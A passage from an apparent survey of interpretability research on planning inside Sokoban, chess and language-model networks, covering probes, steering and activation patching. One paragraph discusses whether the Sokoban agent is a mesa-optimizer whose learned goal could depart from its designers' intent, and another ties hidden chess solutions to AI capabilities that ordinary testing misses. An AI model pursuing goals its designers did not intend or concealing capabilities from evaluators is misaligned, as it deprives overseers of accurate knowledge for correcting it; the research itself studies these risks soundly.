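Bush and colleagues then edited the arrows. They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. They expanded each set to 200 levels by rotating and reflecting the originals. Without any edits, the agent took the short route.

The researchers added the probe's vector w for "never" to the hidden state g at squares on the short way, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way:

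g′ = g + w.

The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used random vectors as the control.

| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
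| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often in some runs, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The probe vectors still did much better at every layer, and the arrows elsewhere on the board changed to fit the new route.

Bush and colleagues also saved the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read the arrows in a saved version, the more additional levels that version solved when given thinking steps.

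Taufeeque and colleagues made a harder test on standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. They changed the hidden state h only as much as necessary to raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

where p is the probe's vector for that direction. Across 24,000 cases, editing a box's direction changed the push as intended 49% of the time. The network often resisted edits that would have trapped a box. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any direction that avoided an obvious trap worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. By the same generous count, editing the agent's own direction worked only 21% of the time.

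That last result differs from the near-perfect control of the agent's path in Bush and colleagues' levels, but those levels tested a long walk before any pushing. On a standard level, the agent's steps mostly follow from the plan for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing.

### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

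The same study's probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. A typical training level takes about 30 steps to solve, so in many levels the hidden state covers the whole solution.

The network has not finished its plan when the level starts, and a wrong push before then can make the level unsolvable. In levels that it solved only with thinking steps, it would otherwise have put the first box on a target about four steps too early. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes gains time by walking in a circle back to where it began, without touching a box. They counted 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most starting within the first five moves. In their version of the game, each move loses 0.1 points, so a four-move circle loses 0.4, which is small compared with the 10 points gained if it saves the level.

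The arrows did improve faster during cycles than at comparable moments in other levels, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60 on a 100-point accuracy scale. But they were also worse to begin with, at 51 points against 68, and a poor plan has more room for improvement. Three interventions make a stronger case that the circles buy time:

- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
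- When the researchers replaced a cycle with a pause of the same length, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.
- When they retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, it stood still more and walked in circles less, while the total time it spent on both stayed about the same.

Nobody programmed the network to work out whether its plan was ready. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear signal in the hidden state that the network was in a cycle, so it is still unclear how the network times its pauses.

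### How the network draws a route

A probe shows that a plan is present but not how the network made it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the planning process to particular weights.

The network has three layers with 32 numbers per square, which gives 96 maps of the board, called channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found that they could interpret many without a probe. Twenty channels each mark future box pushes in one direction, so a "down" channel is high on squares from which a box will move down. Ten do the same for the agent's steps, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mark things such as targets and the next action, or have no clear meaning.

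To check this division, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

Some path channels hold pushes that are up to about ten steps away, and others hold later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

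The network builds a route with filters, or kernels, that act on these channels. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 8, so the plan needs a "push right" arrow on squares 1 to 7. One set of kernels detects the box and the target and puts the first arrows on squares 1 and 7. In the first round of copying, a forward kernel copies the arrow on square 1 to square 2, while a backward kernel copies the arrow on square 7 to square 6. The second round fills squares 3 and 5, and the third fills square 4. Copying from only one end would take six rounds instead of three.

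Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and Bush and colleagues had already suggested it from watching the arrows grow. It can cut a conventional search program's work by much more than half. With three options at every step, a ten-step route has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities, whereas two five-step searches have 2 × 3⁵ = 486 in total. Unlike such a program, the DRC doesn't list routes one by one. The same kernels act on every square at once, so it works on several boxes and targets in parallel.

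Other kernels make a route turn by copying activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so a route tends to run straight until walls or other obstacles stop it by contributing negative values.

Negative values also remove dead ends. The kernels that extend a route can carry a negative value back along it, which erases the last few arrows and lets an alternative grow. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back towards the junction, and the other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route through the wall. Across 512 levels, they repeated this edit in places where the network was deleting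 part of a plan next to a negative square. The edit prevented the deletion 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

When two routes are possible, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. In a simplified version of the arithmetic, each direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half the other's old value. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The gap doubles each time, so a small advantage soon determines the route. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions in the real network, both routes stayed active.

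### Does the network simulate the future?

The kernels encode some of the information that a model of the environment would contain. The kernel that extends a "right" arrow to the next square encodes that a box pushed to the right moves one square to the right, and the negative values at walls encode that some pushes are impossible. Bush and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as an implicit model of the environment.

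The DRC's learned model is much narrower than MuZero's dynamics function. Both groups found a single map that holds pushes from many different times. Neither found the DRC computing a new hidden state for the board after each successive push. The map reflects some consequences beyond a box's own movement, such as a blocked corridor or a target already taken. The DRC can therefore be said to simulate routes, but there is little evidence that it simulates whole board states.

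The evaluation step is harder to identify. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues searched the hidden state for a number representing the value of each candidate plan and found none. They also found that the number of positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in a level did not predict how many thinking steps the network needed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value.

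Their 2025 paper suggests that the activations in the path channels act somewhat like values. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network follows the stronger of two routes. But these activations do not measure how much reward a route would earn. The researchers showed this on a level with one route of seven squares and another of 13. When they started the network with both routes partly drawn and each needing two more arrows, it took the longer one. When the longer route needed three more arrows and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, not because it has compared their lengths.

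This is planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, since the network forms routes, drops those that fail and acts on the rest. It also holds alternatives at the same time, at least in fragments. Unlike MuZero, though, the DRC apparently doesn't follow each alternative to an outcome and compare the results.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further, concluding that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. AI safety researchers use this term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and they worry that the goal could differ from the one its designers intended. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a plain-language account of the replication, uses the same label. The DRC does have a learned procedure that connects boxes to targets, and its preference for whichever route connects first is a small, harmless departure from the reward. Whether that amounts to pursuing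 a goal depends on how much evaluation the term requires. The circuit account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Larger boards and other networks

A procedure that extends routes square by square should also work on a bigger board. The DRC's output network accepts only the original 10-by-10 size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next action from the hidden state. Without retraining, the rest of the network solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 within the original size. One of the larger levels required 128 thinking steps.

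The procedure has a limited range. On levels made of long zigzag lanes, the network succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on anything larger, however much computation time it had. The 2025 study found that it failed because activation fades as a route gets longer, and training on small boards had made the kernels only as strong as those boards required. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could extend routes further, but they also made the plan unstable, with activations changing chaotically from step to step.

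Bush and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanisms are not an accident of one training run. The researchers also found routes they could read and steer in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, and in one with nine layers and a single tick. Five thinking steps improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by only 0.8% in the first network and by 5.3% in the second.

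A network doesn't need memory to form such routes. Both groups examined residual networks, ordinary deep image networks that carry nothing over from one move to the next. In Bush and colleagues' version, the probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth of 24 layers, and those for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how to walk there. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the plan was no better later in a level than at the start, because the network had to compute it again at every move.

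All of these networks keep a separate set of numbers for each square, and in Sokoban most of what matters about a square depends on its neighbours. This makes it unusually easy to store a plan as a map and extend it with small filters. Guez and colleagues' DRC also set record scores on three of five Atari games, but they measured only its performance on those games. Bush and colleagues have begun to probe a DRC that plays Mini Pacman, another maze on a grid, and describe the results as preliminary. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without this kind of layout.

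## Look-ahead in a chess network's single forward pass

The Sokoban network computes for several ticks before each move and carries unfinished work over to the next. A chess network that plays directly from its policy has less opportunity to plan, because it processes the board in one pass through its layers, outputs a move and starts afresh on the next turn. Networks like this can play at grandmaster level. They may do so by recognising patterns, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once, or by working out future moves somewhere between the first layer and the last.

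### Strong chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search. They used Stockfish to value the legal moves in 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion data points. The resulting network runs no search, yet it reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast games on Lichess. This is amortised planning on a large scale, although the network did not reproduce Stockfish's judgement perfectly.

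Chess has far too many positions for a network to memorise, so it must have learned something that generalises, though this could be a large collection of patterns. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position in which another strong network, CF-240M, pushes a pawn to b4 to trap a white rook on b3, but does not do so if White's pawn on b2 is missing. Both look-ahead and a sufficiently detailed pattern detector would produce this behaviour.

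### Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without the search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A slightly smaller version has earned ratings above 2600 on Lichess, which puts it below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

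The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each token. At every layer, each square has a hidden state of 768 numbers, and attention heads can carry information between any two squares. To score a move, the network uses only the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the hidden states of the squares those moves involve.

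The training targets for Leela's policy were visit counts from searches by an earlier version of the program, as in MuZero. A network can match these targets by looking ahead internally or by learning which moves searches tend to favour, so the training method doesn't show which of these Leela does.

### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. (A move here means one turn by one player, so the third move is the solver's second.) They discarded puzzles that a network with only 390,000 parameters could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve them. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, because in those cases they would not know which line to look for. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

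In one puzzle, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook move, the knight move loses the knight. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, the network should have information about h4 before it selects g6.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They altered each puzzle slightly, by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the original solution. Among these alterations, they chose the one that changed the small network's output least, to target what Leela detects and the small network misses. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced one square's hidden state at one layer with its state from the altered puzzle. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct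 move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to that move.

In the knight puzzle, the altered board differed from the original only on h6, so patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although no piece would land there for two more turns. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, because the network reads the score of the knight move from that square.

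The same sequence appeared across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, the researchers took the most sensitive square in each puzzle from the 61 that were neither altered nor the landing square of the first or third move. Patching even that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

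The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### From later moves to earlier ones

For h4 to affect the choice of g6, information has to travel between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out.

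An attention head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights, which determine how much information each square takes from every other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, that connection runs from h4 to g6. Setting the weight between the two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so a large effect from removing one is strong evidence that it belongs to a specific pathway.

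Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 whose attention follows bishop moves and 29 whose attention follows rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack.

The researchers blocked this flow out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

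A probe then tested whether the hidden states identify the third move itself. It copies the arithmetic of an attention head. If t₁ is the first move's landing square and h_y is the hidden state of square y, the probability that the third move lands on y is

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀUᵀV h_t₁ + c),

where training sets the matrices U and V and the number c, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. On puzzles held back from training, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so it could not have worked out the answer by itself. The high figure does depend on the selection of puzzles, since nobody could predict the third move so well if the opponent had several good replies.

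In these puzzles, a future move can be read from the hidden states, affects the output and influences the choice of the move before it. But Jenner and colleagues studied unusually tactical positions, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were much weaker in the other 17%. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not identify the full algorithm that connects these parts.

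### Further moves and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. Patching the seventh move's landing square had only a small effect, and a probe could predict that square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. The seventh move is the solver's fourth and appears to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

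The strength of the effects depended on which squares the moves shared. The effects were strongest when the opponent captured on the square the solver had just reached and the solver then moved elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. They were weakest when the solver's next move landed on the square the opponent had just reached. The pattern was similar for moves one to three and moves three to five, and L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move to the first. Leela therefore seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms at different depths. Cruz also found that L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more when it did not.

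To study alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela's probability was split between two first moves, each with a clear continuation and its own landing squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of one move's follow-up often made Leela more likely to play the other move. The network therefore represents something about both continuations, and each affects the choice of first move.

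This comes closer to a comparison of futures than anything in the original study, but it could also happen without the network comparing the two lines before the output. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score for B will tend to raise the probability of A, even if the network scores each line separately. Consistent with this, L12H12 seemed to carry information within each line and not between them. Many of the puzzles were also less evenly balanced than Cruz intended, and the groups were small. The four that Cruz plots had between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

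In positions that Cruz built by hand, however, where two different first moves each led to checkmate, L12H12 also connected squares from different lines, and Leela sometimes chose neither checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether the network is truly planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way. The two may be hard to separate here, because a head that responds to "captured here, next move there" has learned a pattern, and applying that pattern is part of looking ahead.

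### Solutions that disappear

Both studies mostly examined puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not show what happens to look-ahead when Leela gets the answer wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases by using the logit lens to read off a provisional policy after each layer. This technique sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the network's normal output stage.

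In one puzzle, the queen can capture on f1 with check and force mate on the next turn. These are the probabilities of that move and of the move Leela finally prefers (the layers are numbered from 0, so the final output comes after layer 14):

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
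| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Leela also has a value output, which shares the same 15 layers. When Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela the position after each move, this output put the player's chance of winning at 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the quiet queen move.

They call such cases forgotten puzzles. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela replaces it with a quiet move, one without a capture or a check.

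A middle layer may favour the correct move even if look-ahead did not find it. The queen capture was already the top-ranked move after layer 0, probably because the early layers favour captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

As in solved puzzles, the third move's landing square was unusually important. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, cutting the single connection in L12H12 lowered the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still supporting the right move when the network output the wrong one.

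Look-ahead was present in 86% of the forgotten puzzles tested, according to a test that compared patches on the third move's landing square with patches on random squares. It is less clear how often the provisional solution depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move still led after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed that lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other connections were cut instead. Also cutting the corresponding connection in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These two figures are lower bounds because the information may take other routes, but some of the provisional solutions may depend little on look-ahead.

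### A preference for safe moves

The override happens late. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so it must lose first place in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten evaluation terms of an older Stockfish, which give scores for things such as king safety and threats. For a term c, they calculated the average change that a layer's provisional policy would produce:

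Δc = Σₘ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)],

where π(m) is the probability of move m, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. Over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that threatened the opponent. The later layers placed more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the hidden states after layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Steering in random directions helped much less.

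This steering could work simply by making Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles. In 98% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34% of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the steering does more than restore lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the evaluation terms merely stood in for aggressive moves. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than it predicted. A learned preference for safety is therefore a well-supported explanation of the override, although the researchers have not traced how the network implements it.

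The training objective does not favor the safe move in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, its most visited move was the correct one in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Leela probably was never trained on these positions, and a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games carried over to them.

The full engine can correct the error by searching. Sandmann and colleagues gave it different search budgets, measured in positions evaluated, and compared the normal policy with the provisional one from layer 13:

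| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search succeeds because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, where the win is usually clear. But the normal policy gives the sacrifice a low prior, so the search takes longer to evaluate the move accurately.

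### From mechanism to behaviour

In thousands of puzzles, Leela misses a checkmate two turns away even though its look-ahead mechanism is active and pushes the output in the right direction. Knowing that the mechanism works is therefore not enough to predict that Leela will find the mate, because other influences also affect each move's score. Patching and ablation show that a component has an influence, but predicting behaviour requires knowing how strong that influence is compared with the others, including in cases where the network fails.

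A wrong answer is equally poor evidence that the network cannot find the right one. Leela's solution to the queen puzzle was available at layer 12, and a small change to the hidden states can often restore such solutions. Sandmann and colleagues connect this to the concern that AI models may have capabilities that ordinary testing does not reveal.

Leela's last layer discards some correct sacrifices, but it also accounts for much of the network's strength. The layer 13 policy would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 of the ones the full network solves. In games between the provisional policies, with each playing its most probable move, the layer 13 policy earned a rating of 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

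## Information about future text in a language model's hidden states

Leela computes each move from scratch, but a language model can reuse the hidden states it computed earlier in the text. Several studies have found information in these hidden states about text the model has not yet written, but it is less clear whether the model computes this information for later use.

Hidden states would contain some information about future text even if the model did not plan ahead. If the program running the model always picks the most probable token, anyone with enough computing power could work out the whole continuation from the prompt alone. The relevant question is how much of that work the model has already done when a researcher reads its hidden state.

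### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model produces "New" and then "York". It predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and Pal and colleagues asked whether that state also contains information about "York".

Their simplest method was a linear map from the hidden state to the later token. They also transplanted the hidden state into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then predicted the original continuation. This worked best when they replaced the words of that prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the later token.

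With the trained prompt, accuracy in predicting the token after next was more than 48%, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens. At the layer where the trained prompt did best, the linear maps reached only about 25%. The next token was easiest to predict from the last layer, while the token after it was easiest to predict from the middle layers. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

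The test was easier than it sounds. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The transplant method also received the tokens in between, so it had "New" when predicting "York", and GPT-J often predicts "York" after "New" anyway. Some of the 48% accuracy therefore comes from the decoding model rather than the transplanted state.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

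Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for such findings. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only later, as it would if it started multiplying two numbers while still writing "the answer is". In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, but the result happens to help later too. For example, a model may need to recognise that a text is about France to predict the next word, and that information will also be useful twenty words later.

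To separate the two, they changed how the model learns. In ordinary training, the loss is the sum of the prediction errors at all positions, ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ. The error at position j depends on the computation at j and, through attention, on the computation at every earlier position i. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is therefore a double sum:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ,

where ∇ᵢ is the part of the gradient that passes through the computation at position i. The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at one position to reduce the error at a later one, and these are what encourage pre-caching.

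Wu and colleagues removed the gradient terms that carry the loss at one position back to the computation at earlier positions, and called this myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but it isn't trained to make them useful to later positions, which is called pre-caching. The myopia gap, the extra loss of a myopic model compared with an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

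They first tried this on a toy task. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

Position n never needs sin(10xₙ) for its own output. But if it computes that sine anyway, later positions only have to add up ten stored values. Otherwise they have to compute ten sines at once, which is hard for the small two-layer network in the experiment. These are the losses, divided by p:

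| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sines. The ordinary networks learned to compute them in advance even at p = 0.01, when a given sine has only a 10% chance of being used in the next ten positions. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the hidden state after the first layer. A linear probe can't compute that sine from xₙ, so the network must have computed it.

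Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the incentive to help later positions, which is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone. But this pre-caching can support planning without itself being planning, because the network was computing information for later use, not predicting its own future output.

On ordinary text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage and worse later on, as we would expect if the ordinary model spends some of its early computation on later words.

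Wu and colleagues also measured how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model loses by preparing for later tokens. They trained a second model that read its earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary one, so it could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. For a model as small as GPT-2, breadcrumbs explain most of the information about future text in the hidden states.

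The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest model tested. Those models started from ordinary pre-trained weights, so part of their gap may come from adapting to the new training method. Current models are far larger, and the trend suggests they pre-cache more, but the experiments do not show how much.

### Properties of a whole response

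Other researchers have looked for information about much longer stretches of text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded hidden states after a model had read the prompt but before it had produced anything. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
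- the animal that would appear in a story
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

The probes did better than chance on all six properties, in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also worked, though less accurately, on data sets other than the one they were trained on. For the properties that Dong and colleagues tested at several model sizes, the probes did better on larger models in the same family. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probes.

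Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt. But many of these properties can be guessed from the prompt. A problem with many quantities tends to need a long solution, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Someone who had read a few thousand of a model's responses could probably make similar predictions without access to its hidden states. The comparison with chance does not rule this out, and neither does the transfer between data sets, since hard problems need more steps in both sets. A better baseline would be a probe trained on the text of the prompt, like the raw-board probes in the Sokoban study.

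The probes for the story animal and for the correctness of an answer were most accurate near the beginning and end of the response and less accurate in the middle. Dong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first outlines the response and then writes word by word, and that the outcome becomes clearer near the end as text accumulates. However, they trained these probes on the prompt's hidden states, so the dip may mean only that the model stores the same information differently once it has started writing.

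Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the information about the animal affects the story. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often identify which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer.

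They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and in every layer replaced the hidden states at the last token with those from the other prompt. If these states determined the animal, the story should contain the other prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and in more than 70% the story kept the original animal.

This result counts against a plan stored at the last token of the prompt. It does not rule out a plan spread over several positions, since the model could still read the rest of the original prompt. It also does not establish that the probe was inferring the animal from the prompt's subject matter, because Hanna and Ameisen did not train a probe on the text alone. But they noticed that the words before the animal were rarely specific to it. In one continuation, a "small, curious fox" ran into a garage, and the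 same description would have suited a cat.

### The next paragraph

Predicting one property of a response requires much less information than reconstructing its text. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole paragraphs written by Llama-3.2-3B using only the hidden states at the paragraph break before them.

They had two methods. One inserted these hidden states into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank context and let it write. The other used a linear map to convert them into the kind of vector that SONAR, a separate text-encoding system, uses to represent a passage, and SONAR then turned the vector into text. They compared the results with the paragraph the model had actually written, using a similarity score based on text embeddings:

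| Information available | Mean similarity to the actual paragraph |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, inserted into a blank context | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states, converted into a SONAR vector | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break therefore carried about as much information about the upcoming text as its first five tokens. The subject was easier to recover from them than the details. With SONAR, 76% of the reconstructions were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. The blank-context method matched the subject less often, at 43%, but recovered such details 15% of the time. An attempt to read an outline of the whole document from the hidden states at the end of the prompt recovered little beyond the general subject.

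Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning if it contains decodable information about text it has not yet generated. By this definition, a model that counts upwards in twos is planning. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe could exploit correlations to infer a plan that is not there. The document's topic is an obvious source of such correlations, because the prompts typically gave a title and a list of subjects to cover. None of the baselines tests how well someone could guess the next paragraph from the topic alone.

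Another experiment examined when the information appears. Gemma-2-9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on assigned topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. The researchers inserted hidden states from positions around the break into a blank context and measured how closely the resulting text resembled the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to gather information about the next paragraph only when choosing that paragraph's first word requires it, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation.

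### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

In a control on ordinary prose, Ma and Rui found that probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, which puts a limit on how far ahead exact words can be read. They used three models' continuations of passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's five best guesses. The result was the same at every layer of all three models.

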